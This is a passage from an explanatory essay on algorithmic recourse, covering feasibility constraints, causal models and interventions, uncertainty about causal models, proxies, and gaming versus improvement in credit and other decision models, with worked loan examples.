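Some of these differences reflect different views of what recourse is for. An analyst who thinks, as Arunkumar does, that borrowing less is a different request will freeze the loan amount. An action set that lets a program recommend that an applicant support a different number of people is harder to defend.

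Kothari and colleagues want audits to rest on constraints that nobody could dispute and that an analyst can find in the dataset's description. These constraints include physical limits, the rule that a person cannot be both married and single, and a ban on changes to protected attributes. The ban is partly a moral rule, even if everyone accepts it. The factual constraints also need checking. In one of their action sets, the indicator for a debt ratio of at least 1 can only increase, so a borrower's ratio can rise to 1 or more but cannot fall back below 1. This looks like a mistake, and it could make a refusal seem more final than it is.

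When stakeholders disagree, Kothari and colleagues recommend running the search with only the constraints that everyone accepts. Suppose a lender thinks an applicant could move to another city, and the applicant says she cannot. The search should then allow the move. If it still finds no way to approval, none exists on either view, because adding her constraint could only reduce the permitted changes. If it does find a way, that way may depend on the move she has ruled out. The method can therefore show that a model leaves people without options (the subject of a later section), but not that a recommendation is acceptable. Kothari and colleagues also suggest writing the constraints in ordinary language, so that people without technical training can challenge them. Limits that apply to only one person, such as an illness, will not appear in the description of a dataset.

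*Against Immutability* (Clarke, 2015) describes how American courts often hold that discrimination law protects immutable characteristics, such as sex and race. In a series of cases, gay rights advocates persuaded courts to extend the idea to traits that are too important for anyone to be asked to change, even if they could. Sexual orientation and religion are the standard examples. Freezing birthplace in an action set corresponds to the older test, and freezing marital status to the newer one.

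Clarke considers how the newer test would apply to obesity, pregnancy and criminal records, and argues that it does not avoid the older test's problems. In an obesity case, for example, a court has to ask whether the person could have lost weight under the older test, or whether her weight is important enough to who she is under the newer one. She could fail both tests and still have lost a job to prejudice. A review of the article, published on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss recent scholarship, also stresses that people can face systematic bias over traits that are not central to their identity.

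Criminal records are also a hard case for recourse, because nobody can undo a conviction but the law sometimes allows a person to have the record cleared. Ustun and colleagues suggest that if a model uses age and criminal history to predict reoffending, defendants should be able to clear their history and so reverse a prediction that they will reoffend. Otherwise, they argue, the model would use age alone to predict that some people will reoffend.

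In law, an employer may lose the right to use a trait that a court finds immutable. But when an analyst marks a feature as immutable for an algorithmic explanation, this only stops the program from recommending that the feature change, and the lender can still use it.

### Counterfactuals about race and sex

Holding race fixed keeps it out of the advice, but it can still appear in an explanation, as it did in Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual for the black law student. Some philosophers and social scientists doubt that a counterfactual about race has a clear meaning when it is about a person.

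In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) imagine Nora, who earns $40,000 and cannot get a loan. One explanation is that she would have received it with an income of $60,000. Another is that she would have received it if she had not been Latina. The two explanations have the same form, but it is much harder to say what would make the second one true.

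On one account, which goes back to the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which its condition holds. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that similarity is vague and that different orderings of the worlds can give contradictory answers. The loan rule from the beginning illustrates this. It approves anyone whose salary plus five times her bank balance reaches $225,000, and it contains no information about ethnicity. Suppose the applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is Latina:

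- In one imagined world, her ethnicity is different and her finances are the same. Her score is still 200,000, and the lender refuses her.
- In another, her family has a different history and could help her when she was young, so she has $30,000 in the bank. Her score is 225,000, and the lender approves her.

The first world is closer in its finances, while the second is closer in how families pass on wealth. The loan rule does not determine which kind of closeness matters.

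The other account uses a causal model, a set of equations that state how each variable depends on its causes. Kusner and colleagues built a test of fairness on it in 2017, which Kasirzadeh and Smart discuss. A predictor passes if, for every possible prediction *y* and every alternative value *a′* of a protected attribute such as race,

$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big) = P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big).$$

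Here *A* is the protected attribute, *a* is the person's actual value, *Ŷ* is the prediction, *X* stands for the other features and *U* for background factors outside the model. One infers the possible values of *U* from the person's actual record, sets *A* to *a* or to another value *a′*, and works out the prediction in each case. The equation requires both settings to give the same probabilities.

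The calculation is definite once someone has drawn the causal model. Kasirzadeh and Smart see the difficulty in drawing the model, which first requires a theory of what race is and of what would stay the same about a person if their race were different. They argue that using counterfactuals this way can require an incoherent theory of social categories.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct a similar objection at modularity, the assumption that one can intervene on one causal pathway without changing the dependencies along the others. They argue that this assumption fails for sex, because many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what it is as a social status. In the same way, being unmarried is part of being a bachelor rather than an effect of it, so nobody can marry and remain a bachelor. If some of the ways a society treats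 women are part of what it is to be a woman in that society, a diagram with an arrow from sex to that treatment misdescribes the relation. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann instead propose diagramming the features that constitute a group and asking how the group's social meaning would change if those features were different.

One can reply that an explanation of a model need not describe another version of Nora. To test how the software behaves, an auditor can change the entry for ethnicity in her record, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. Karimi and colleagues suggest calling existing explanations of this kind "contrastive" rather than "counterfactual", because they do not take causes into account. In similar experiments with job applications, researchers send out identical CVs under different names, which changes what employers believe about an applicant without changing anybody's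 race.

This reply seems right, but it limits what the explanation can establish. Changing the entry can show that a model uses ethnicity directly, which may be all Nora needs to challenge the decision, but not how she would have fared had she lived her life with a different ethnicity. If the model has no entry for ethnicity, the test is impossible, although other features may carry much of the same information.

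Kasirzadeh and Smart do not call for a complete ban either. They note that medicine and public health sometimes use race or gender openly, as in prostate cancer screening, and they ask anyone who relies on counterfactuals about such characteristics to state the assumptions and value judgments they are making. The dispute matters less in practice for recourse, since Nora cannot act on her ethnicity whichever account is correct.

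### Possible for the person, likely in the data

A change is feasible if the person can make it, and the resulting record is plausible if real people are likely to have a similar one. Karimi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a credit score. A higher score is plausible because the data may well contain someone who has one and otherwise resembles the applicant, but it is not feasible for her to change her score directly.

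Turbal and colleagues chose counterfactuals for the German credit data from the records of real people, which guarantees that each one is plausible. Before they added constraints, one of the program's recommendations still included a change in the applicant's age, which the applicant could not act on. Once they froze age and asked for fewer changes, the program recommended a smaller loan over a shorter period.

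Feasible changes can also be implausible. For example, someone on a low salary who inherits money may have a combination of income and savings that hardly anyone else has. Ustun and colleagues warn that a search limited to changes seen in the data can miss a change that would work. Such a limit could harm unusual applicants most, because few records resemble theirs.

Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, define feasibility without plausibility and measure the two separately. Their comparison includes LiCE, a program that favours likely records, and a version of it without that preference. On all three datasets, every counterfactual from both versions respected the limits on which features could change and in which direction, but the version without the preference produced much less likely records. All of DiCE's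 counterfactuals for the German data would have reversed the decision, but only 0.4% respected those limits.

Checking plausibility is still useful, partly because it can catch constraints that an analyst forgot to write down. If nobody in the data has two cards but unpaid balances on three, a program that avoids unlikely records will probably avoid that combination. But records with and without a doctorate are both plausible, so a program that checks only plausibility could suggest that someone with a doctorate change to not having one, which a person can't do.

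## When changing one feature changes others

The applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000 fell 25,000 points short of approval. In one of her counterfactual explanations, she is approved with a salary of $100,000, assuming her balance stays at $25,000 after the raise. But people who earn more tend to save more, and her lender gives a dollar in the bank five times the weight of a dollar of salary, so a smaller raise might be enough. How much smaller depends on how her savings would change with her salary, which the lender's rule doesn't cover.

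### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of equations stating how each variable gets its value from its causes. For the loan example, Karimi and colleagues suppose that people who want to buy a home save 30% of their salary:

$$\text{salary} := U_1, \qquad \text{balance} := 0.3 \times \text{salary} + U_2.$$

The symbol := gives each equation a direction. Salary helps to determine the balance, and the equation can't be rearranged to make the balance determine the salary. *U*₁ and *U*₂ stand for causes that the model leaves out. *U*₂ is a personal term that differs between people on the same salary, for example because one has inherited money and another has an expensive hobby. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) suggests thinking of such terms as the variation that the rest of the model does not explain. Drawing an arrow from each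 cause to its effect turns the equations into a causal graph, which here has one arrow between features, from salary to balance.

An intervention sets a variable by acting on it. In the model, this means replacing the variable's own equation with the chosen value and keeping all the other equations. Setting the applicant's salary to $85,000 therefore changes her balance too, but setting her balance to $30,000 does not change her salary, because her employer does not base her pay on her bank balance.

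Intervening on a variable can have quite different results from observing it. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, adds a safety deposit box to the loan example. Customers rent one if they have more than $1,000,000 in savings, so everyone with a box gets a loan, and a program trained on past applications could learn to predict approval from the box. But renting a box doesn't increase a customer's savings or cause the loan to be approved.

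### How far a raise goes

To find out what a raise would do for this applicant in particular, Karimi and colleagues use three steps that come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Infer the personal term from her record. Someone on $75,000 would have 0.3 × 75,000 = $22,500 without it, and she has $25,000, so her personal term is $2,500.
2. Set her salary to $85,000.
3. Recompute her balance with the same personal term, which gives 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

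Her score is then 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, and the lender approves the loan. A raise of $10,000 is enough, although the counterfactual required $25,000. Each extra dollar of salary adds 2.5 points to her score instead of 1, because it also adds 30 cents to her balance, which the lender multiplies by five. If her salary reached $100,000, her balance would grow to $32,500 and her score would exceed the threshold by 37,500 points.

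A search for the nearest approved record can easily miss this solution. The record with $85,000 and $28,000 differs from hers by $13,000 in total, while the one with a $30,000 balance differs by only $5,000. But she has to bring about only the $10,000 raise herself. With the typical deviations supposed earlier, that raise costs 10,000 / 20,000 = 0.5, compared with 1.25 for the $25,000 raise and 1.67 for another $5,000 in the bank. (If cost is simply the number of dollars she has to find, the $5,000 deposit is still the best choice.)

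The smaller raise works only if she keeps saving. If she spends the whole raise, her balance stays at $25,000, her score is 210,000 and the lender refuses her again. The equation also leaves out time, although she would need time to save the extra $3,000.

Beckers describes a similar trap. An applicant hears that an income of $50,000 and an initial deposit of $25,000 are enough for the loan. This is true because the applicant also saves 30% of income and so has $40,000. The applicant decides that such high savings are unnecessary, spends $20,000 and is no longer eligible. Like Ustun and colleagues, Beckers wants explanations to list what a person must leave alone, but distinguishes leaving a variable alone from holding it fixed. Telling the woman on $75,000 that her balance must not change would ruin the advice she was given, because her balance has to rise with her salary.

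### Side effects that work against the person

Karimi and colleagues' other example is a farming team that wants a better rice yield. The yield depends on temperature, sunlight, water and seed quality, and the team's main choice is where to plant. If a counterfactual explanation gives a higher altitude as the change that would improve the yield, the team may move uphill and find that the predicted yield has not improved, because the temperature drops by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude.

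Invented numbers make the failure easy to see. Let every 100 metres add 2 points to the predicted yield and every degree add 3. With the temperature unchanged, a field 200 metres higher would gain 4 points. The real field is also two degrees cooler, so it loses 6 points and ends up 2 points worse than the old one. (Moving would probably change the sunlight and rainfall as well, much as a new job changes both income and length of employment.)

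The same thing can happen with money. In an example from Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, a lender approves people whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1, on a standardised scale. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 needs to widen the gap by 0.5. If spending did not depend on income, 0.5 more income would do. But if each extra unit of income raises spending by α, the gap widens by only 1 − α, and the increase she needs is

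$$\delta = \frac{0.5}{1-\alpha} \qquad \text{for } \alpha < 1.$$

Someone who spends half of any extra income needs their income to rise by 1, and someone who spends 80% of it needs a rise of 2.5. No rise is enough for people who spend all of the extra income or more.

Ignoring the link between features therefore led to needlessly demanding advice for the woman with the savings and useless advice for the farmers. Even rough causal knowledge helps to tell such cases apart. An analyst who knows that a raise never reduces anyone's savings can be sure that a $100,000 salary would get the woman the loan, without knowing how much of the raise she would save.

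### When counterfactual advice is sure to work

Karimi and colleagues trace these problems to two assumptions that people make when they turn a nearest counterfactual into a recommendation:

- The difference between the two records is the action, so anyone who makes exactly those changes will end up with the counterfactual record.
- Distance tracks cost, so a record that is further away takes more effort to reach.

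The assumption about the action holds if no feature affects any other. It also holds if the person keeps every other feature unchanged, but that can be hard. The rice farmers would have to heat their field, and a distance function would not count that effort because the temperature is the same in both records. In that case, distance does not measure effort either.

Their main result states when the advice is safe. Suppose each personal term is simply added in its equation, as in the loan example. Let *I* be the set of features that the person acts on and δᵢ the change in feature *i*. After the action, the feature's value is

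$$x_i' = \begin{cases} x_i + \delta_i & \text{if } i \in I,\\ x_i + f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i') - f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here *f*ᵢ is the equation for feature *i* without its personal term, and paᵢ and paᵢ′ are the old and new values of the feature's direct causes. The applicant's balance after the raise is then 25,000 + 25,500 − 22,500 = 28,000, as before.

Suppose the person changes only the features that differ in the counterfactual. Her new record is guaranteed to match the counterfactual only if those features don't affect any others. In that case, the causes of every other feature keep their old values, so the two *f*ᵢ terms cancel and the other features stay the same. Otherwise, at least one other feature will generally change too, and she ends up with a different record, unless the relevant equations happen to be flat over the range of the change.

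The $30,000 balance passes this test, because the balance affects nothing else in the model. The $100,000 salary fails it, although it would still get her the loan. Side effects on the rest of her record can help or hurt, and nobody can tell which from the decision rule alone. A lender could avoid this risk by naming only features that don't affect others, but that would rule out advice to look for a better-paid job or a side job, which may suit her best.

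Karimi and colleagues propose searching over interventions instead:

$$\min_{A} \ \mathrm{cost}(A; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_A) \neq h(x), \quad A \in \mathcal{F}.$$

*A* is a set of interventions, 𝓕 contains those that are feasible for the person, and *x*ᴬ (written as a subscript in the formula) is the record that the three steps produce. The paper proves that the best intervention never has a higher cost than the action taken from a counterfactual, provided that action is feasible and works. This is because the search already includes that action among its candidates. The size of the difference in cost matters in practice, and it has to be measured from data.

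### Replacing a cause or adding to it

The interventions described so far replace whatever normally determines a variable. In a randomised trial, for example, a researcher decides who takes aspirin, so the patients' own habits no longer determine this. Some actions by decision subjects work the same way. Rice farmers who build a climate-controlled greenhouse set the temperature themselves, so altitude no longer affects it.

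Many actions add to the existing causes instead. If the applicant's family lends her money, she still saves part of her salary, and it would be unwise to advise her to stop. For an additive intervention, the formula becomes

$$x_i' = x_i + \delta_i + f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i') - f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i),$$

with δᵢ = 0 for features she does not act on.

Suppose she gets a $6,000 raise, which brings her salary to $81,000, and she saves $1,800 of the raise. Her family also lends her $2,000. If the loan adds to her savings, her balance is 25,000 + 1,800 + 2,000 = $28,800. She then scores exactly 225,000, and the lender approves her. An analyst who assumes the loan replaces the $1,800 would set her balance at $27,000, calculate a score of 216,000, and wrongly advise her that the plan fails.

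Someone has to choose the kind of intervention based on what the variable means, because the equations do not determine which is right. Sometimes only one kind is possible. Karimi and colleagues point out that a patient who injects insulin cannot switch off the body's own regulation of it, so the injection can only add to the insulin already there.

### The German credit demonstration

Karimi and colleagues tested their method on part of the German credit dataset. Their causal graph has arrows from gender and age to the loan amount, and from the loan amount to the repayment period. They estimated the equations by linear regression and measured effort by dividing each change by the feature's range and adding the results.

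The advice to the 32-year-old man, to wait one year instead of six and borrow $800 less, came from this test. Across 50 people the model classified as risky, recommendations from a search that ignored the links between features required 39% more effort on average when the decision model was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

These percentages depend heavily on how effort is measured. The advice to the man counted as 42% less effort than waiting six years, or about as much as waiting three and a half. He would actually wait only one year, so under the cost function, borrowing $800 less is equivalent to waiting another two and a half years. Someone who needs the full $1,938 for a particular purchase might disagree, and so might someone who would happily borrow less to get the money now.

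They also depend on the fitted equations. The man's repayment period falls by two months because people in the data with smaller loans tend to have shorter repayment periods. That doesn't show that his would shorten if he asked for less, and he might well prefer to keep the 24 months and make smaller payments. Nobody followed the advice and applied again, so the comparison measures how much effort the causal method saves if its equations are right.

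### When nobody knows the causal model

The main objection to causal recourse is that it needs a causal model, which is rarely known. Karimi and colleagues accept this, but reply that the objection applies to any method that advises people to act. A search that leaves out causal links still assumes either that the features do not affect each other or that people can keep them fixed without effort. Beckers considers it obvious that features are rarely independent.

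I think the reply is sound but limited, because showing that another method makes a false assumption does not supply the right equations. Recent work often still takes those equations as given. Sabu and colleagues treat causal links as known constraints and discard suggestions that violate them. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) studies how recommended actions affect both people's features and the outcomes that a lender wants to predict. It assumes a known causal model and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future work.

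Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, proved that if the features a person acts on affect other features, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without knowing the true causal equations, no matter how much data they have or what type. This is because two causal models can match on everything anyone could observe, including the results of randomised experiments, and still predict different outcomes for a particular person who takes the same action.

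Plečko and colleagues give a compact example. To make it concrete, let *X* record whether someone has taken a course (1 for yes, 0 for no), let *W* be a test score, and let the lender approve anyone with *W* of at least 1. The personal term *U* follows a normal distribution with mean 0. The two candidate equations are

$$W := X + U \qquad \text{and} \qquad W := X + (-1)^{X}\, U.$$

Under both equations, scores are spread around 0 for people without the course and around 1 for people with it, with the same spread. An experiment that assigned the course at random would find an average benefit of 1 in either case. But the equations give different results for someone without the course who scores 0.5, so that *U* = 0.5. Under the equation on the left, the course would raise this person's score to 1.5, and the lender would approve the application. Under the equation on the right, the course reverses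 people's standing relative to the average, so this person would still score 0.5 and the lender would refuse.

It is implausible that a course would reverse everyone's standing, and analysts use roughly this reasoning to deal with the problem. They assume that the equations have a reasonable form, so the advice is only as reliable as that assumption.

### Advice that allows for uncertainty

If certainty is out of reach, an analyst can look for actions that will probably work. In the paper on imperfect causal knowledge, Karimi and colleagues assume that the graph is known and propose two methods. One assumes that personal terms are normally distributed and simply added. Instead of choosing a single equation for each feature, it averages over many curves that fit the data, using a technique called a Gaussian process, and so obtains a range of possible results for the individual. It then recommends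 the cheapest action for which

$$\mathbb{E}[h] \ \ge\ 0.5 + \gamma \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[h]},$$

where *h* is the decision model's output, 0.5 is the threshold for approval, and a larger γ demands a wider safety margin when the result is less certain.

The other method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on people who share the features that the action does not change, so it discards some information about the individual. In the loan example, if personal terms average zero, people on a salary of *s* have an average balance of 0.3*s* and an average score of 2.5*s*, which reaches 225,000 at a salary of $90,000. The method therefore recommends a raise of $15,000 to the applicant who needs only $10,000, since it does not account for her saving slightly more than average. It would also recommend a salary of $90,000 to someone whose personal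 term is −$2,500, who would then score only 212,500.

Karimi and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated loan problem with seven variables. They had written the true equations themselves, so they could check whether each recommendation would have worked. With a logistic regression as the decision model, the results were as follows, with cost as a percentage of the features' range:

| How the analyst models the causes | Recommendations that worked | Average cost |
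|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| One linear fit | 19% | 15.4 |
| One flexible fit (kernel regression) | 41% | 15.6 |
| Average over many curves | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average effect on similar people (neural network) | 94% | 23.7 |

The linear fit produced advice that appeared to require slightly less change than the best possible advice, but four out of five people who followed it would have been refused again. It did much better with other decision models: 80% of people would have been accepted with a neural network and 94% with a random forest. The German credit demonstration also used linear fits, but nobody can calculate its success rate because the true equations are unknown. Averaging over many curves produced advice that required about 14% more change than advice based on the true equations. Part of the averaging method's success probably comes from its safety margin, which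 the single fits did not have.

### Whether a population's equation describes one person

Home-seekers may save 30% of their salaries on average without this applicant saving 30% of a raise. Her record contains one salary and one balance, and many different equations fit that single pair exactly:

| Share of a raise she saves | Personal term | Balance after a $10,000 raise | Score | Decision | Raise she needs |
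|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25,000 | $25,000 | 210,000 | Refused | $25,000 |
| 10% | $17,500 | $26,000 | 215,000 | Refused | About $16,700 |
| 30% | $2,500 | $28,000 | 225,000 | Approved | $10,000 |
| 40% | −$5,000 | $29,000 | 230,000 | Approved | About $8,300 |

If she saves none of the raise, she needs the full $25,000 in the counterfactual. The causal calculation is personal only in that it keeps her personal term, and it uses the same 30% for her as for everyone else. She probably knows better than the lender what she would do with a raise, so the lender could ask her.

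Researchers who estimate the effects of medicines or advertising face the same difficulty. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment at the same time, so these researchers report averages over groups. A counterfactual explanation concerns one person, but it relies on correlations that the decision model found in its training data, which may not match what happens when that person acts.

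The personal term may also change between one application and the next. Plečko and colleagues illustrate this with a student who fails an exam and considers going to office hours before the resit. The score is

$$T = X + 2U_1 - U_2 + U_3,$$

where *X* is 1 for a student who attends office hours and 0 otherwise, and the personal terms are ability, stress and sleep. Each of these is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the pass mark is 1. The student did not attend and scored 0. If all three personal terms stay the same, attending raises the score to exactly 1 and the student passes. If only ability stays the same, while stress and sleep are drawn afresh, the chance of passing is one half.

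Karimi and colleagues suggested keeping the personal term fixed where it mostly describes the individual, and using the group method where it mostly describes changing circumstances. Plečko and colleagues allow the term to be a mixture of both, but the proportions cannot be estimated from ordinary data, in which each person appears once. They can be estimated from records of the same people before and after they acted. These records cover only people who acted after the lender refused them, and the method can correct for this only if the choice to act depends on recorded features. If determined people are more likely both to act and to succeed, and nobody has recorded determination, the estimates will be too optimistic.

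### Several graphs that fit the same data

Everything so far assumes that the directions of the arrows are known, but data often don't determine those either. A correlation between salary and balance fits an arrow in either direction. Savings could raise a salary, because someone with money in the bank can afford to retrain or to wait for a better job. If the arrow runs only from balance to salary, a raise won't increase her balance and she needs the full $25,000.

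Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, look for actions that work whichever causal graph is right. In their mortgage example, either savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving, and it is impossible to tell which from the data. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other, but changing both savings and debt works under both and takes only slightly more effort.

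There may be no single action that works under every graph, so Li and colleagues also tried requiring an action to work under only a share of them. In simulations with a chain of 20 variables, 20 graphs fitted equally well. When an action had to work under all 20, the method found advice for 341 of 1,000 people, and the advice worked for 251. When an action had to work under 80% of them, the method found advice for 436 people, but it worked for only 184, even though all 436 recommendations had passed a fresh check against the fitted models. An action can meet the 80% requirement and still fail under up to four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph could be one of them.

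In a simulated loan problem, the results depended heavily on which actions were available. With four possible graphs, the stricter method found advice for 94% of applicants when they could add to their savings directly, and for 20% when they could not. This fell to 2% when the direction of causation between income and savings was also uncertain, which raised the number of possible graphs to eight. So the method can seldom help someone whose only way to increase savings is to earn more, unless the analyst knows that income raises savings.

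### Hidden common causes

Suppose wealthy parents tend to give their children both a better education and gifts of money. The education raises the children's salaries, and the gifts raise their balances. The lender has no record of the parents' wealth. A regression of balance on salary might have a slope of 0.3 even though people save only 10% of a raise, because the remaining 0.2 comes from the parents. When the applicant gets her $10,000 raise, her parents do not become richer, so her balance rises by $1,000 instead of the $3,000 the regression predicts. She scores 215,000, as in the second row of the table above, and the lender refuses her.

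More records of the same kind would only confirm the slope of 0.3. The methods of Karimi, Plečko, Li and their colleagues all assume there are no hidden common causes, so averaging over many curves or graphs does not protect against them.

In their paper on imperfect causal knowledge, Karimi and colleagues mention several ways to handle this uncertainty, including using experimental data, restricting advice to actions whose effects the data can identify, and working with upper and lower bounds. If the analyst is confident that people save between 10% and 30% of a raise, a raise of about $16,700 is enough at any rate in that range. Advice to put another $5,000 in the bank avoids the problem because it does not depend on what share of a raise people save.

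### Small errors in the record

Even with a perfect causal model, the easiest action that would get an applicant approved can fail if her data are slightly wrong. After her $10,000 raise, the applicant scores exactly 225,000, the lender's threshold. If her balance had really been $24,999 instead of $25,000, she would score 224,995 and the lender would refuse her. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf, 2022) proves a general result under conditions that most recourse methods meet, including that larger changes take more effort and that anyone who can make a change can also make a smaller one. Under these conditions, some arbitrarily small error in a person's features is enough to make the easiest action fail, because that action only just reaches the threshold.

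Tests on five datasets, one of them partly simulated, confirmed this. The smallest errors found to spoil each recommendation were between a millionth and a hundredth of a standard deviation. These are worst cases, and a random error of the same size would often do no harm or even help. But incomes and balances vary by far more than that from month to month.

The remedy is again a margin, whose size depends partly on causal links. If the applicant's salary is $1,000 lower than recorded, her savings also fall by $300, and she loses 2,500 points instead of 1,000. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that, for linear rules and linear causal equations, one can calculate the largest loss that an error of a given size could cause and raise the threshold by that amount before searching for advice.

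This margin requires extra effort from the person who follows the advice, and for some people no action may be safe enough. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore also propose training the decision model to rely more on features that people can act on and to respond more evenly to small changes. This made safe advice easier to find. It also reduced the model's accuracy by up to 3% on two of the five datasets, so the lender would bear part of the burden.

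## Features that stand in for something else

The equations in the previous section linked an applicant's salary to her bank balance, and both to the lender's decision. They left out whether she will repay the loan, which is what the lender most wants to know. Lenders cannot observe this in advance, so they rely on features that were correlated with repayment among earlier borrowers. Some of these features, such as spare income, help people repay. Others are proxies, which a lender uses because they are correlated with something the model does not observe. An applicant who changes only a proxy may get the loan without becoming any more likely to repay it.

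### When only the proxy changes

A test score measures skill and can serve as a proxy for it because skilled people tend to score well. But scores also have other causes. In the exam example from Plečko and colleagues, these were stress and sleep, so a student who resits the exam may get a different mark without having followed any advice. If a job candidate scores higher because she slept well or saw the questions beforehand, the employer gets a worker who is no more skilled than before. Income on an application form is also a measurement, since typing a higher figure doesn't change the applicant's actual income.

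Other proxies share a cause with the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues attribute the original correlation in the example of the family that buys books because a model counts them to how much a family values knowledge. Parents who value knowledge buy books and presumably also help with homework. Buying books does not change how a family treats learning, so unless someone reads the books, the child's prospects stay about the same.

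A feature can also stand in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode does for race in a racially segregated city. Suppose borrowers in one district repaid less often because their families had less wealth. A model that includes neither race nor wealth can still use the postcode to predict this difference. Moving away would not change a borrower's race or her family's wealth, so it would change her chance of repaying only through the effects of the move itself, such as a higher rent.

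### Telephones and social media

The reason a proxy works is often unclear. In the German credit data, one feature records whether the applicant has a telephone. Ustun and colleagues list seven sets of changes that would reverse the decisions for two refused applicants, and three include getting a telephone. In all three, the applicant also has to borrow less for a shorter time. One man, for example, would have to cut his loan from $15,857 to $3,684, repay it in 21 months instead of 36, and get a telephone.

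People with steady jobs and fixed addresses may simply have been more likely to own a telephone. In that case, getting one would not make a person more likely to repay. But a telephone may also have helped people hear about work, or helped the bank remind them of a late payment, and then getting one would make repayment somewhat more likely. A model that weights and adds features could give the telephone the same weight in either case.

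Ustun and colleagues mention social-media presence as an "ancillary" feature that people can easily manipulate, and contrast it with income, which is causally related to creditworthiness. They suggest measuring people's incentive to manipulate a model by comparing the easiest change that uses only causal features with the easiest change that includes at least one ancillary feature. This audit is useful, but someone has to sort the features into causal and ancillary first, and a professional profile that brings in job offers would be hard to classify.

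### Asthma as a stand-in for intensive care

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One method produced the rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The features did not include intensive care, so asthma stood in for it.

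Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the researchers considered them too risky to use on patients because nobody could see what other patterns like this they contained. They chose logistic regression, where they could correct the weight on asthma by hand. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project and found the asthma pattern again. They say the model can be repaired by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, and the researchers suspected the same explanation.

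No one would advise a patient to acquire asthma, but there was a danger that a hospital would send asthmatic patients home because their predicted risk was low, taking away the care that had kept it low. Unlike a proxy such as the books, asthma did make these patients safer, because it got them into intensive care. That effect depended on doctors continuing to respond to asthma in the same way, so even a causal link between a feature and an outcome can be a poor guide to action.

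### Gaming and improvement

Strategic classification is the study of how people adapt to decision rules and how decision makers should allow for this. Researchers in this field distinguish gaming from improvement. Gaming makes a model's prediction more favorable without changing the actual outcome, such as repayment, while improvement makes both better. Opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score, an example from *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, is gaming.

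A constructed example shows how the two come apart. A lender predicts each applicant's chance of repaying, in percent, as

$$30 + 10 \times \text{spare income} + 20 \times \text{telephone}, \qquad \text{approve if at least } 80.$$

Spare income is what the applicant has left each month, in hundreds of dollars, and telephone is 1 for people who have one and 0 for everyone else. The formula fits past borrowers perfectly, but steady jobs, not telephones, helped them repay. The lender does not record whether applicants have steady jobs, but the past borrowers who had one were exactly those who had a telephone. The true formula has "steady job" in place of "telephone".

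A new applicant has $300 to spare each month, no steady job and no telephone. Her predicted chance is 60%, and so is her true chance. These are some of the things she could do, with invented figures for the effort:

| What she does | Days of effort | Predicted chance | True chance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60% | 60% | Refused |
| Gets a telephone | 1 | 80% | 60% | Approved |
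| Pays off a debt, which frees $200 a month | 60 | 80% | 80% | Approved |
| Finds a steady job but gets no telephone | 90 | 60% | 80% | Refused |

A search for the easiest change will recommend getting a telephone. If 100 people like her follow this advice, the lender will expect 20 of them to default, but 40 will. If she instead finds a steady job, which is what made earlier borrowers reliable, the lender will still refuse her because she has no telephone.

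Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define improvement for a person with features *x* as

$$I(f; x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y_{X := \Delta(x,f)} \mid X = x\,\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y \mid X = x\,\big].$$

Here *f* is the decision rule and Δ(*x*, *f*) is the set of feature values the person ends up with after responding to it. The first term is the expected outcome after that response, and the second is the expected outcome without it. For the applicant, the telephone gives 60 − 60 = 0 and paying off the debt gives 80 − 60 = 20. In their terms, a rule encourages improvement if the average difference over everyone is above zero, and gaming otherwise.

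### Why causal knowledge is needed

The table includes the true chance only because the example came with the true formula. Miller and colleagues give a more realistic example, a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help write. Contributing may make programmers more skilled, or skilled programmers may contribute more. An applicant who starts contributing is improving only in the first case, and records of skill and contributions can look alike in both. Intuition can also mislead. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality does not raise productivity, although it sounds as if it would.

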